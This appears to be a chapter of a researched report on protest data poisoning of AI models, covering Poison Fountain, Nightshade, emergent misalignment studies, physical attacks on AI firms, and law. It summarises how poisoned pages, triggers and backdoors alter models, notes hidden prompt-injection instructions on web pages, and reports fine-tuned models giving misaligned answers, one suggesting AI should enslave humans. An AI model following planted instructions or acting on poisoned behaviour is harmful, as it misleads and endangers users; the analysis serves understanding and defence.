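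In one test, researchers replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with false claims about vaccines. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that this took 2,000 articles. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, harmful completions then rose by 4.8%, while the model's scores on standard language tests stayed the same.

The rise was modest, and the team measured it with prompts designed to bring out harmful answers, so it doesn't mean one patient in twenty would get bad advice. The unchanged test scores are more worrying. NYU Langone, the hospital where the research took place, says the most popular public tests for medical models couldn't detect the poisoned ones either. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* reports a similar result for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, after fine-tuning on poisoned medical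 data. Scores probably change little because an exam that covers all of medicine has few questions about any one subject, so a model can get those wrong without losing many points.

Nobody knows how many articles it would take to poison a commercial model. The 2,000 articles shared no trigger, so accurate pages about vaccines would have counteracted them. If the poisoned share of the training data matters most, poisoning a model trained on ten trillion tokens would take about 200,000 articles of the same average length, 500 tokens. At the 13% survival rate that Poison Fountain's text had in FineWeb's pipeline, someone would have to get crawlers to collect about 1.5 million pages. If the number of articles matters more than the share, about 15,000 pages would be enough for 2,000 to survive.

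None of the protests seen so far could reach either number, and none has concentrated on medicine. A campaign of Poison Fountain's size that repeated one false claim about one drug would be more dangerous.

*Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* calls it impractical and prohibitively expensive for developers to have doctors read the training data first. Alber and colleagues instead checked the model's answers against a database of known medical relationships, such as which drugs treat which diseases. The checker caught 91.9% of harmful answers, and 81.3% of the answers it flagged were harmful. For every 1,000 harmful answers, it would miss 81 and wrongly flag about 210 harmless ones. A hospital might accept those error rates, but someone using a general chatbot at home has no such checker.

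### Faulty code

When Zhang and colleagues read Poison Fountain's code, they found broken logic in 56.7% of the files and a real function used wrongly in 57.9%, with many files containing both. They didn't examine whether the mistakes made programs insecure.

Many mistakes of this kind would annoy a programmer without endangering anyone. If an AI coding tool writes a program that throws away a list it should save, the programmer will probably find out the first time she runs it. A mistake is more dangerous if the program seems to work. Suppose a shop's website should show an order only to the customer who placed it, and the tool reverses that check on one rarely used page. The site might pass every ordinary test even though strangers could read customers' addresses.

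Poison Fountain's mistakes vary, so they are unlikely to teach a model one specific behavior. Deliberate attacks such as TrojanPuzzle, which targets models that complete programmers' code, repeat a single pattern. The public filters removed only a few more of TrojanPuzzle's files than of the clean originals. A deliberate backdoor could be much worse than random mistakes. For example, Hu and colleagues' backdoored agent sometimes downloaded and ran an attacker's program.

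Faulty code can also reach programmers even if no model is trained on it. At least one protest tool uploads poisoned code to GitHub disguised as ordinary projects, and a person or an AI coding agent could copy from them the same day. Visitors to those projects see the same faulty code as crawlers do, unlike visitors to a website that uses Poison Fountain.

### False news in search answers

False news reached users in the DuckDuckGo hoax, but it did little damage because anyone could check whether the president was alive. A false page about a recalled medicine or a closed evacuation route would be harder to check and more urgent to the reader.

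Hidden instructions on a web page are a worse threat to search tools than false claims, since the model may follow them as though they came from its user. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* describes such instructions as often a more pressing risk than data poisoning for tools that look up documents or act on a user's behalf. The rabies hoax did not need hidden instructions, but a hostile imitator could try to plant them the same way.

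Poison Fountain could also affect search answers if a participating website forwards search robots as well as training robots. Suppose a mountain rescue club forwards both kinds to protest against AI. A hiker who asks a chatbot about avalanche warnings might then get an answer based on older or less reliable pages, because the search robot received a faulty software manual instead of the club's warning. The club would see nothing wrong, since its website would look normal to visitors.

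### When bad training data changes a model's character

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained insecure code that the users hadn't asked for and weren't warned about. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release for the study's publication in Nature, reports that the model then wrote insecure code over 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% before fine-tuning. When asked for philosophical thoughts, it suggested that AI should enslave humans.

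The researchers named this effect emergent misalignment. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts that it didn't appear when they trained models on secure code, or on insecure code that users had requested for teaching. So insecure code alone didn't seem to be the cause. The model may have learned that it was the sort of assistant that harms people who trust it.

Training on bad advice has the same effect. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, fine-tuned four public models on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. They then asked each model eight open-ended questions, 30 times each, and had another model grade the answers. Between 17% and 35% of the answers were misaligned. After training on good advice, no model gave more than one misaligned answer in 240.

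The team also examined the models' internals and found that training on bad advice had strengthened patterns linked to manipulation, sarcasm and requests to break the rules, and weakened patterns linked to refusing harmful requests. When they artificially strengthened a single pattern in a well-behaved model, 62% of its answers became misaligned. The model had evidently already learned a misaligned character from the stories and arguments in its pretraining data, and training on bad advice brought it out.

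Insecure code and bad medical advice can hurt people, but most protest poison is merely false. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on harmless falsehoods could also make a model misaligned. They fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter model on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport, sorted into five levels of wrongness. For example, a mildly wrong trivia answer puts the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, and an extremely wrong one has it floating in the Gulf of Mexico. After fine-tuning on the mildest mathematical errors, 4% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with over 60% after fine-tuning on the most extreme errors.

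The models that misbehaved most had learned to give wrong answers without believing them. In multiple-choice tests, they still preferred the true answer. The researchers then taught models 12 false facts, one at a time, using two sets of examples for each. One set only asserted the falsehood, while the other described a coherent world in which it was true. The second set produced less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts, apparently because the models believed the falsehood more.

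A lie may therefore do more harm to users if it is convincing and more to the model's character if it is not. Poison Fountain's mistakes are mostly subtle, which puts them nearer the 4% end. The absurd stories on r/poisonai are further from what a model has already learned, but they include plenty of supporting detail, and nobody has tested them.

Safety filters wouldn't catch either kind of poisoned data. A standard filter for harmful text flagged at most 2.2% of any false-fact dataset, because the datasets contained no harmful text.

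### Hidden by dilution

In practice, bad examples would usually be mixed with many good ones. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversations. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to the usual questions were misaligned, but this rose to 22.3% when the researchers asked it to format its answers like Python code. Even with 5% insecure code, models gave misaligned answers when a request resembled the bad examples.

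In a second experiment, the team trained models to write recipes that added poisonous ingredients to fish dishes but not to other food. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o answered ordinary questions normally. But it gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, and never when a user said they were bored on a road trip.

Users can mention fishing by accident, unlike a backdoor's secret phrase. A developer who tested the model only with general questions would release it without finding the fault. Further training on up to 10,000 good conversations didn't reliably fix the insecure-code models.

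Clarke and colleagues had a similar result with a smaller model that they trained to cheat on tasks. They varied the number of bad examples from none to all 970. Without special instructions in the prompt, the model gave misaligned answers 3% to 5% of the time on average, however many bad examples it had seen. An ordinary safety test would therefore have revealed almost nothing about how much of the data was poisoned.

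### Does the effect carry over to pretraining?

All these models became misaligned during fine-tuning on a few thousand examples, which developers normally write or choose themselves. Protesters' pages, if they are used at all, mostly end up in pretraining data, where they would make up perhaps one page in millions. None of these teams tested whether such small amounts of bad pretraining data cause emergent misalignment.

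There are several reasons to doubt this. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web pages for the ones that most strongly activated the villainous patterns, then fine-tuned models on them. The pages didn't reliably make the models misaligned. The highest rate of misalignment was 4.6%, in a model that also answered nearly a third of the questions incoherently. These were human-written pages about topics such as villains and domination, so a few scattered software manuals with mistakes seem much less likely to have an effect.

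The timing of the poisoning also matters. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) points out that the effect arises when a model is trained further after safety training, and that the model may partly be forgetting that training. Pretraining comes first, so a model at that stage has no safety training to forget. Early in pretraining, it also has few beliefs for a false page to contradict. Graf and colleagues found that later training removed most of a planted preference from their larger models.

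Some results point the other way. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that text about AI behaviour in the pretraining data influenced how models behaved even after later training. It also found that no pretraining mixture protected models from emergent misalignment once they were fine-tuned on bad data. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) varied the share of misaligned pretraining data in a small artificial setting. For an easy task, the share made little difference to how far misalignment spread after fine-tuning, but for a hard one, a measure of the spread rose from about 0.20 to 0.37. However, the smallest share tested was 32.5%, far more than the trace amounts protesters could hope to add.

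Dubiński and colleagues think that diluted poison in realistic training might cause a model to misbehave only when something in the request resembles the poison. Their fine-tuning results make this a reasonable guess but don't establish it.

A more plausible route is through the developers' own data processing. Many developers have a model turn web pages into questions and answers for training. When Vetter and colleagues did this with their villainous pages, one model trained on the resulting pairs gave misaligned answers 10.4% of the time, although training on the pages themselves had largely failed to cause misalignment. Pairs made from randomly chosen pages produced a rate of 4.0% in the same model, so both the subject matter and the format mattered. Graf and colleagues had already found that about two-thirds of false claims survive rewriting. If a developer converted Poison Fountain's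 pages this way, a few of their mistakes could end up in fine-tuning data, in the question-and-answer format that has caused misalignment in experiments. They would still be a tiny share of that data, and most would be too subtle to have much effect.

### One feed, many websites

Poison Fountain's greatest risk may be that one developer can change what every participating website serves, which happened 11 times in five months. A website owner can look at a sample page, but the next crawler will get a different one.

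So far the pages contain unrelated mistakes, which is about the least efficient way to poison a model. In an afternoon, the operator could put the same trigger, followed by the same behaviour, on every page, and the 250-document finding would start to apply. The network of 125 to 480 websites estimated in the last section could barely make a model worse in general, but it might be large enough to plant a backdoor. Nobody has published a count of the participating sites, and the 250-document finding comes from models much smaller than today's largest.

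The developer may not want to do this, but the owners also depend on nobody else gaining control of the service. Somebody could steal the developer's password, buy the project, or register its web address if the developer let it lapse. Zhang and colleagues cite research showing that an attacker could have poisoned 0.01% of two large image datasets for about $60 by buying expired web addresses. The datasets were lists of web addresses, so whoever bought the expired ones could decide what the next developer downloaded from them.

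Without taking over the original, a criminal group or a government could launch its own service, describe it as a protest and invite website owners to join. Poison Fountain's makers are anonymous, so owners have grown used to trusting people they can't identify. The volunteers would still believe they were protesting, even though the pages served the purposes of whoever ran the imitation.

It would also be hard to clean up afterwards, because crawl records only help with addresses that somebody already knows about.

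There is no public evidence that anyone has misused the feed. But owners who only want to keep crawlers away gain nothing by taking this risk, since they can block crawlers or run a trap on their own server and still control what their site sends out.

### Who is hit hardest

Protesters mostly aim at the largest AI companies, which are among the best protected. These companies can pay for licensed text, train on archives that predate the poison, and employ people to look for it. A university group or a small company is more likely to download a public dataset and trust whatever filtering its makers did.

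Developers who publish their data face an additional problem. Graf and colleagues point out that projects such as Olmo reveal their exact sources and filters, so an attacker can test poisoned data against them before releasing it. Attackers can't do this with a company that keeps its methods secret. Protest poisoning could therefore do the most harm to the developers who are most open about what they take, an outcome that an artist angry about secret scraping would be unlikely to want.

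Less-used languages are also more exposed, because they have less genuine text to dilute the false pages. Ten thousand bad pages are a negligible share of English web text, but they would be one in a hundred in a language with a million usable pages. Poison Fountain is a minor threat to these languages because its text is mainly in English, but a similar service in Icelandic or Yoruba would need far fewer pages to have an effect.

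Users who can't check an answer are at greatest risk. A doctor who sees a strange dose will probably look it up, but a patient who asked the chatbot because she couldn't afford a doctor may have nothing to compare it with. A beginner who can't read the code he asked for may have the same problem. Neither the patient nor the beginner helped decide how the company got its data.

### Closed archives and better checks

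Poisoning can also affect people who never use a poisoned model. If publishing a dataset helps attackers, developers have one more reason to keep it secret. Outsiders would then find it harder to learn whose work a company has used, which artists have been demanding to know. They would also find it harder to measure poisoning. Zhang and colleagues could find a Nepenthes page in FineWeb only because anyone can download the dataset. No company has publicly said that it keeps its data closed because of protesters, though, and copyright lawsuits and competition already give companies strong reasons to do so.

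The wider conflict over AI scraping is also limiting what public archives can save. In August 2025 Reddit said it would stop the Internet Archive, a non-profit library of old web pages, from saving most of its site, because AI companies had been taking Reddit posts from the archive. Newspapers including The Guardian and The New York Times have since restricted the archive's access too. More than a million Cloudflare customers had already chosen to block AI crawlers by July 2025. These decisions were responses to scraping, not poisoning, but historians and reporters still lose pages as a result.

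Poison also damages archives by adding pages that no human visitor ever saw. The generated pages found so far are a negligible part of Common Crawl. Researchers would have a problem if thousands of ordinary websites began serving archives different pages from the ones they show readers.

Protesters have also given developers a reason to check where their data comes from. TechRadar called poisoning "both an act of protest and a genuine security concern", and the defences that work against protesters also work against other attackers. A developer who learns to distrust unexplained changes on a website will be better protected against both Poison Fountain and a foreign government.

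Some fixes are fairly easy. Graf and colleagues found that 85.2% of the pages with comment sections used WordPress, a popular program for running websites. If its makers limited anonymous or automated comments by default, that single change could close much of this route for poisoning data, and readers would see less spam.

Such checks have a downside for the people protesters want to help. The easiest way to judge a source is by its reputation, which favours large publishers over an illustrator with a small website. Her pages might carry less weight in training, which she may welcome. But if search tools adopt the same standards, she could disappear from their answers and might lose some clients.

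### Conditions that raise the risk

Of the three best-known cases, Nightshade is the least dangerous to users, because the faults it causes are easy to see and rarely matter. The DuckDuckGo hoax is the only one known to have misled a public AI tool. Poison Fountain has had no demonstrated effect on any model, but it could become the most dangerous without any website owner changing anything.

| Condition | Riskier when | Nightshade | Poison Fountain | DuckDuckGo hoax |
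|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent error or noise | Many pages teach the same believable error | Coherent: each poisoned word gets one wrong subject | Believable pages, but unrelated errors | One coherent claim |
| Narrow or broad topic | Narrow, so that tests miss it and few true pages contradict it | Narrow, though it spreads to related words | Broad | Very narrow |
| Stage reached | Fine-tuning, or answers shown to users | Training, in researchers' own tests | A public archive; no known training set | Answers shown to users |
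| Control of the feed | One person can change what many sites serve | Each artist alters their own pictures | One developer controls every site's pages | No feed; an outside website ran the story |
| Use of the model | People act on answers they can't check | Making pictures, where faults are visible | Potentially code or advice, where faults may be hidden | News, which readers could check |

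## Escalation to physical sabotage, and the response of police, courts and platforms

While some of AI's opponents published false pages in 2026, others attacked buildings, power supplies and people. In mid-September about ten people smashed the windows of a Montreal office building belonging to Mila, Quebec's artificial intelligence institute, and sprayed slogans on the walls, including "burn the data centers". Vandals also hit the offices of a nearby AI company. Wilkins (2026) reported this under the headline *Protestors Ransack AI Lab*, though the police reported only broken windows and graffiti. Police questioned a 25-year-old woman found near the scene and released her without conditions.

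### The attacks of 2026

Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, thinks this kind of violence had been growing for years. Few people noticed until somebody threw a petrol bomb at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The table combines incidents from *A Silent Escalation* (Lubrano, 2026) with two later ones.

| Date in 2026 | Place | What happened | Apparent target |
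|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the year | Berlin | A group called Vulkangruppe burned power cables, leaving thousands without electricity | Technology in general |
| Early April | Rome | Police detained a man accused of planning terrorist acts | Technology in general |
| 6 April | Near Bourges, France | Saboteurs damaged electrical equipment and cut power to arms factories | Industry and weapons |
| 6 April | Indianapolis | Somebody fired 13 shots into a councilman's home | A local data centre |
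| 10 April | San Francisco | A man threw a petrol bomb at Altman's home | AI companies |
| Mid-September | Montreal | Vandals damaged two AI offices | AI and data centres |
| Early November | Amsterdam | Protesters broke into a Microsoft construction site | Data centres |

Only the last four incidents were clearly about AI. The man detained in Rome allegedly admired the Unabomber, Theodore Kaczynski, whose bombs killed three people in the United States in the 1980s and 1990s.

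In 2025 the threats were mostly online. That November The Soufan Center (2025), a security research group, described calls to destroy data centres before the centres could take away people's livelihoods. Demonstrators in Nepal had recently set fire to a data centre in Kathmandu, but it wasn't used for AI.

The San Francisco case is the best documented. *Beyond Misuse* (Veilleux-Lepage, 2026) recounts the allegations. A 20-year-old from Texas attacked the house, then walked to OpenAI's headquarters and told the guards he meant to burn it down and kill anyone inside. He was carrying kerosene and a list of AI executives, board members and investors with their home addresses. He had written online that the race to build advanced AI would probably end in human extinction.

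Nobody was hurt. The U.S. Department of Justice announced federal charges of attempting to destroy property with explosives and possessing an unregistered firearm (*Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, 2026). California prosecutors added charges of attempted arson and the attempted murder of Altman and a security guard. The state charges carry between 19 years and life in prison (OPB, *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home*, 2026). In June the police were looking for a possible accomplice, a young woman who had phoned the suspect's hotel to ask for a late checkout (Maxwell, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, 2026). A judge set a date for the preliminary hearing in July (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026).

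The Indianapolis councilman had supported a data centre in his district less than a week before the shooting. Whoever fired the shots left a note under his doormat reading "No Data Centers".

The Amsterdam break-in led to far more arrests than any of the others. Dutch police arrested hundreds of people and seized break-in tools, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hundreds arrested after Microsoft data center protest turns violent*. Opponents of data centres had planned protests in 16 countries for the same weekend, according to International Business Times' *Backlash Against Data Centers Grows* (2026).

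Most opponents of data centres are peaceful, including most of those arrested. Morales (2026) counted 37 arrests at data centre protests by early August in *At least 37 people arrested in 2026 so far for protesting*, mostly for breaking "petty rules". By the end of 2025, hundreds of local groups across 42 US states opposed data centres, according to figures quoted in The Soufan Center's *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026).

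### Are data poisoners involved?

There is no public evidence that data poisoners took part in any of these attacks. Lubrano's survey covers violence against infrastructure and people but never mentions poisoned data. This doesn't rule out their involvement, because the people behind Poison Fountain are anonymous and their other activities are unknown.

The man accused of attacking Altman's home and the makers of Poison Fountain both believe that AI threatens the human species, as do many people who have never sabotaged anything. The suspect had joined a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development and often posted on its chat server. The group has distanced itself from the attack. The same fear has led some people to lobby politicians, others to publish faulty code, and one, allegedly, to throw a petrol bomb, so it can't explain on its own why they chose such different methods.

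Opponents of data centres mostly complain about other things, including electricity prices, water pollution and noise. Data poisoning, such as a false report about a baseball game in Kansas City, would do little about these problems.

The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* likewise argues that the shooting in Indianapolis and the petrol bomb in San Francisco don't establish a unified movement, though they happened within four days of each other. If the people who committed the violence don't clearly belong together, there is even less reason to group them with artists who alter their pictures.

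### Does milder sabotage lead to violence?

Data poisoning could be a first step towards violence, because someone who has already broken one rule for the cause may find it easier to break the next. It could also replace violence by giving angry people a way to protest from home. Both have happened in other protest movements.

The animal rights movement is the most worrying precedent. Veilleux-Lepage describes how some activists moved from destroying property to using letter bombs and car bombs and intimidating researchers' families. Some researchers left the field. The activists argued that laws protecting a harmful practice are illegitimate, so a higher duty allowed them to act against individuals.

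The Earth Liberation Front, a network of radical environmentalists, is a counterexample. Veilleux-Lepage attributes 239 significant arsons or bombings to it between 1995 and 2010, yet it isn't known to have killed anyone. It did widen its targets, from logging and similar industries to university farms that grew genetically modified crops.

The official response seems to have greatly affected whether the movement against nuclear power escalated. Veilleux-Lepage cites Dieter Rucht's comparison of such movements in several countries, which found that governments that talked to their opponents early and made concessions avoided the worst escalation. In 1977 French police killed one protester and wounded more than 100 others at the site of the Superphénix reactor, and parts of the previously peaceful movement then turned to sabotage.

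Some sabotage is meant only to expose a weakness. In 2018 Greenpeace crashed a Superman-shaped drone into a spent-fuel building at a French nuclear plant. Within days a parliamentary inquiry had raised the security failings. A protester could similarly plant a harmless phrase in a model and then announce having done so. Such a protester would have no obvious reason to move on to violence.

These cases can't show how likely a data poisoner is to become violent. Researchers usually study people who committed violence and look back at what they did earlier, which leaves out everyone who stopped at the milder stage. Suppose five of 10,000 poisoners later attacked a building. To know whether poisoning had made them more dangerous, researchers would also need the rate among equally angry people who had never poisoned anything, and nobody has either figure. Lubrano says no comprehensive global database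 of anti-technology attacks exists, and Veilleux-Lepage presents his work as an untested theory.

He does identify one warning sign. He argues that the most consistent precondition for violence is the belief that there is no legitimate way left to get a grievance addressed. Poison Fountain's anonymous member expressed something close to this belief when he said that nobody could stop AI and only weapons were left. By contrast, an artist who poisons pictures to push companies into buying licences still thinks negotiation is possible.

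Veilleux-Lepage also expects attackers to switch to easier targets as the obvious ones become better protected, for example from chief executives with bodyguards to local councillors without them. Better data filters seem unlikely to push most poisoners towards physical attacks in the same way. Poisoning a web page takes different skills from burning a power cable and carries much less personal risk, so a poisoner who meets a better filter is more likely to look for a way round it or give up.

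### Who the authorities are watching

US agencies had begun to treat hostility to technology as a security threat before the April attacks. A police intelligence centre in Philadelphia produced a bulletin on 4 December 2025 with about three pages on threats to data centres. Sledge and Biddle (2026) published the bulletin in June 2026 in *Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking "First Amendment Activity" Critical of AI*, and reported that police were scanning social media for posts opposing data centres. A critic quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) called the bulletin "just another effort by law enforcement to demonize community opposition".

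In May the magazine WIRED obtained more than 1,000 pages of unpublished reports from the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and fusion centres, where local and federal agencies share intelligence. IFP's *US Law Enforcement Warns of 'Anti-Tech Extremism' as AI Hatred Grows* (2026), a summary on a New York University website, calls the new "anti-tech extremism" category "worryingly broad". It links the effort to a presidential memorandum, which it says tells the Justice Department to target people with "anti-capitalism" beliefs, among others.

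Computing's *US agencies cite 'anti-tech extremism' amid AI backlash* says a bulletin from Virginia warned that extremists "may" carry out surveillance or planning around technology sites, but the news site SOFX says the bulletin warned that they had already done so. The FBI told WIRED that it investigates people who commit or intend to commit violence and other federal crimes.

In September, Krištopaitytė (2026) reported in *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists* that Anthropic was building a system to monitor activism against AI.

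Some monitoring is reasonable when a man is carrying a list of executives' home addresses. But Lubrano and Veilleux-Lepage warn against treating lawful critics as extremists, partly because it could make violence more likely by appearing to confirm that peaceful objections are useless. Veilleux-Lepage told The National (2026) that regulation isn't necessarily a concession to people with a grievance. He thought many in the technology industry had reacted wrongly to a pause on new data centres announced in New York State. If he is right, laws that give opponents a say could improve security more than issuing another bulletin would.

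A broad category could also affect people who poison training data. An illustrator who downloads Nightshade and complains about AI online might turn up in the same police search as someone who threatens to burn down a data centre, even though she has threatened nobody.

### When poisoned data counts as damage

Nobody in these cases was charged with data poisoning, and it isn't clear that any protester has faced a charge or a lawsuit over it. In the essay that Stuff republished, the Monash researchers said that criminal penalties might apply under US or UK law, but they gave no example. The legal position has to be worked out from the wording of the statutes and from rulings about other kinds of interference.

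The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to knowingly cause the transmission of information or code and thereby intentionally damage a protected computer without authorisation. This offence doesn't require a break-in. Nearly any computer connected to the internet counts as protected, and the Act defines damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information.

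A prosecutor could argue that a backdoor impairs the integrity of a model. Intent would be fairly easy to show for Poison Fountain, because its makers have announced that they want to damage AI systems. That openness also makes their protest a little more like civil disobedience as Rawls defined it.

The defence would reply that nobody broke into anything, because the company's crawler requested the page and the company chose to train on it. If a filter had removed the page, there would have been no damage, although US law also punishes attempts.

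The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 may be easier to apply because it doesn't require actual damage. Under section 3, a person commits an offence by knowingly doing an unauthorised act in relation to a computer, if they intend to impair a program or the reliability of data, or are reckless about whether the act will do so. The maximum sentence is normally ten years. The difficulty is showing that the act was unauthorised, since a company that sends out a crawler has invited websites to respond to it.

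An English case from 2006 suggests how a court might treat web pages written to sabotage AI training. A teenager had sent his former employer about five million emails. The High Court held that a company with an email address consents to receiving ordinary emails, but not emails sent to disrupt its system. By the same reasoning, a crawler's operator might consent to receiving ordinary pages, mistakes included, but not pages written to harm its model. The comparison is imperfect because the company hadn't requested the teenager's emails, whereas a website sends pages only when a crawler requests them.

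### What a company would have to prove

A developer could also sue. Under the US Act it would usually need to show losses of at least $5,000 in a year. The cost of investigating counts towards this, so a week or two of work by a couple of engineers could be enough.

Proving that a particular protester caused the loss would be much harder. The developer would have to show that the protester's pages passed its filters, that it trained on them, and that they made the model worse. The clearest way would be to retrain the model without those pages, which could cost far more than an illustrator could pay in damages. The developer might also have to reveal what else it had copied, and a company that artists are already suing over copyright has good reason to avoid that.

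Older civil claims have limits too. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a former employee had sent emails criticising Intel to as many as 35,000 of its staff. The California Supreme Court ruled that this wasn't trespass to Intel's property, because the emails hadn't damaged its computers or stopped them working. Intel's real objection was to what the emails said. Poisoned text also does harm through its content, but a developer could argue that a spoiled model is a kind of damage that Intel never suffered.

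The Monash researchers say that interfering with a model would probably breach an AI company's terms of service. Those terms are a contract that binds only people who have accepted it, usually by opening an account. An illustrator who has never used ChatGPT, for example, hasn't agreed to any OpenAI terms about the pictures on her own website.

A user harmed by a poisoned model might have the most sympathetic claim. If someone deliberately published a false dose for a medicine on a web page and a chatbot repeated it to a patient, a court might well hold the writer responsible. The patient would still have to trace the answer to that page, and would probably find it easier to sue the chatbot's maker.

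### Four ways to poison, four levels of risk

The legal risk depends heavily on whose computer the protester uses and what they were allowed to do with it.

| What the protester does | Legal risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Alters their own pictures | Low | They own the work and its caption is true |
| Serves false pages to crawlers from their own site | Uncertain | They control the site, but the pages have no purpose except to mislead crawlers |
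| Posts false text on other people's sites | Moderate | They have usually agreed to the site's rules |
| Tampers with training from inside a company | High | They are misusing access they were given for work |

An artist who alters her own picture and posts it can say that visitors see a genuine painting of a heron. Her position would be much weaker if she sold a company the right to train on the picture and secretly delivered a poisoned copy, because she would be cheating a customer.

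A website owner who feeds false pages to crawlers has a better defence if the site's robots.txt file disallowed those crawlers, because only operators that ignored the file would collect the pages. An owner who welcomed the crawlers would find it harder to claim self-defence. If Poison Fountain began distributing something worse than faulty code, owners who pass on its pages might have to convince the police that they hadn't known.

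The most likely penalty for sabotage on other people's sites comes from the platform, which can delete posts and close accounts without going to court, as Stack Overflow did when users defaced their answers. It can also decide to do nothing, as Reddit did with r/poisonai. A prosecutor is unlikely to pursue someone for posting a few jokes on a forum that welcomes them. Graf and colleagues' estimate implies that 250 successes would take 186,000 comments, and a program that left that many on strangers' blogs would look much more like an attack on those sites.

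Insiders face the greatest risk of punishment. In 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, accused an intern of interfering with a research team's model training by tampering with code. It dismissed him in August and, according to reports in November, was suing him in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology. ByteDance said its commercial models weren't affected and that online rumours had greatly exaggerated its losses.

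ByteDance said the intern had interfered with the training process, which isn't the same as planting false data. According to press reports, he was unhappy with how his team allocated computing resources, which is a workplace grievance rather than a protest against AI. The case is still a useful comparison because ByteDance knew whom to accuse, had employed him, and could search its own machines for traces of what he had done. A developer suing an outside protester would lack these advantages.

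In the United States, an insider like this could face the same damage charge as an outsider. A 2021 Supreme Court ruling, *Van Buren v. United States*, made it harder to prosecute people for misusing a computer they are allowed to access, but it concerned unauthorised access, which the damage offence doesn't require. Prosecutors can also act quickly against employees. In October 2026 an OpenAI engineer lost his job and faced federal charges over a listening device allegedly hidden at the company's headquarters, according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee accused of planting a bug* (2026). That case did not involve a model's training.

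### Why the EU puts the duty on developers

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be resilient against outsiders who try to change how they behave. Where appropriate, this must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, which the Act mentions by name. Article 55 requires adequate cybersecurity for the most powerful general-purpose models.

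The Act works much like product safety rules. A toymaker has to check its paint for lead, even if a dishonest supplier put it there, because the toymaker chooses the paint and can test it. Similarly, a developer chooses its training data and can test the finished model. Regulators can also find the developer, whereas a poisoner may be anonymous and live on another continent. The developer has the same duty whether the false pages came from an angry artist, a fraudster or a foreign government, so nobody has to establish the motive first.

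Poisoning can still be a crime in the EU, where member states have criminal laws against interfering with computer data, based on a 2013 directive. But a company that sells a recruitment tool can't meet its duties under the Act just by pointing out that somebody else planted the bad data.

### Is it illegal to remove a cloak?

The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act probably doesn't protect the cloaks that artists add to their pictures with Glaze and Nightshade. The Act bans people from circumventing a technical measure that effectively controls access to a copyrighted work, such as the encryption on a film disc. Anyone can open a cloaked picture and look at it without a password or key.

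The same Act has a second rule for measures that protect a copyright owner's rights, such as the right to stop copying. It bans making or distributing tools for getting round these measures, but not getting round them. A company that wrote its own cloak remover could therefore break the rule even if it only used the program privately, while a company that ran somebody else's program might not. An artist would also have to show that the cloak limits something copyright covers. Glaze doesn't stop anyone from copying the file, and it protects a style, which copyright doesn't cover.

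European artists may have a better argument. The EU's 2001 copyright directive covers technology designed to prevent or restrict uses of a work that the owner hasn't authorised, including by "transformation of the work". A cloak transforms the picture, and Nightshade's makers designed it to discourage unauthorised training. But the directive also requires the measure to be effective, meaning that it achieves its protective purpose. A company accused of removing cloaks could cite the experiments of Hönig and colleagues as evidence that they never worked well enough to qualify. The artist could answer that the law protects encryption even though people break it.

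## Whether consent and licensing remove the motive

An artist who could refuse AI training, or set her own price for it, would have much less reason to poison her pictures. Companies and governments have taken some steps towards this since 2024, but most of the new arrangements leave the decision to whoever runs the website or owns the copyright, and that often isn't the artist.

| Arrangement | Who decides | Who receives money | Can an individual artist refuse? |
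|---|---|---|---|
| Shared "no AI training" signal | Whoever runs the server | Nobody | On her own site, if companies obey |
| EU opt-out | Copyright owner | Nobody, unless a licence follows | Yes, if she owns the rights and software can read her refusal |
| UK copyright law | Copyright owner | The owner, if a company buys a licence | In principle, for training in the UK |
| Cloudflare's paid crawling | Site owner | Site owner | On her own site |
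| RSL licensing standard | Site owner | Site owner | On her own site, if companies obey |
| Anthropic settlement | The parties and a judge | Authors and publishers | She could leave it and sue separately |
| News and forum licences | Publisher or platform | Publisher or platform | Usually not |
| Shutterstock's image licences | Shutterstock | Shutterstock and its contributors | Yes, for future datasets |
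| Recent music licences | Record company, with artists' consent for some uses | Record company and artists | Partly |

### A refusal that depends on goodwill

Kelley, an Anthropic employee, proposed the shared signal as an addition to robots.txt on 30 October 2026, in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*. Site owners can use one entry to tell every participating company not to train on their site, instead of listing each crawler. Anthropic is already adopting the signal, and OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* promises to do so "in the coming months". According to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*, Google plans to follow in 2027, but Meta has made no commitment.

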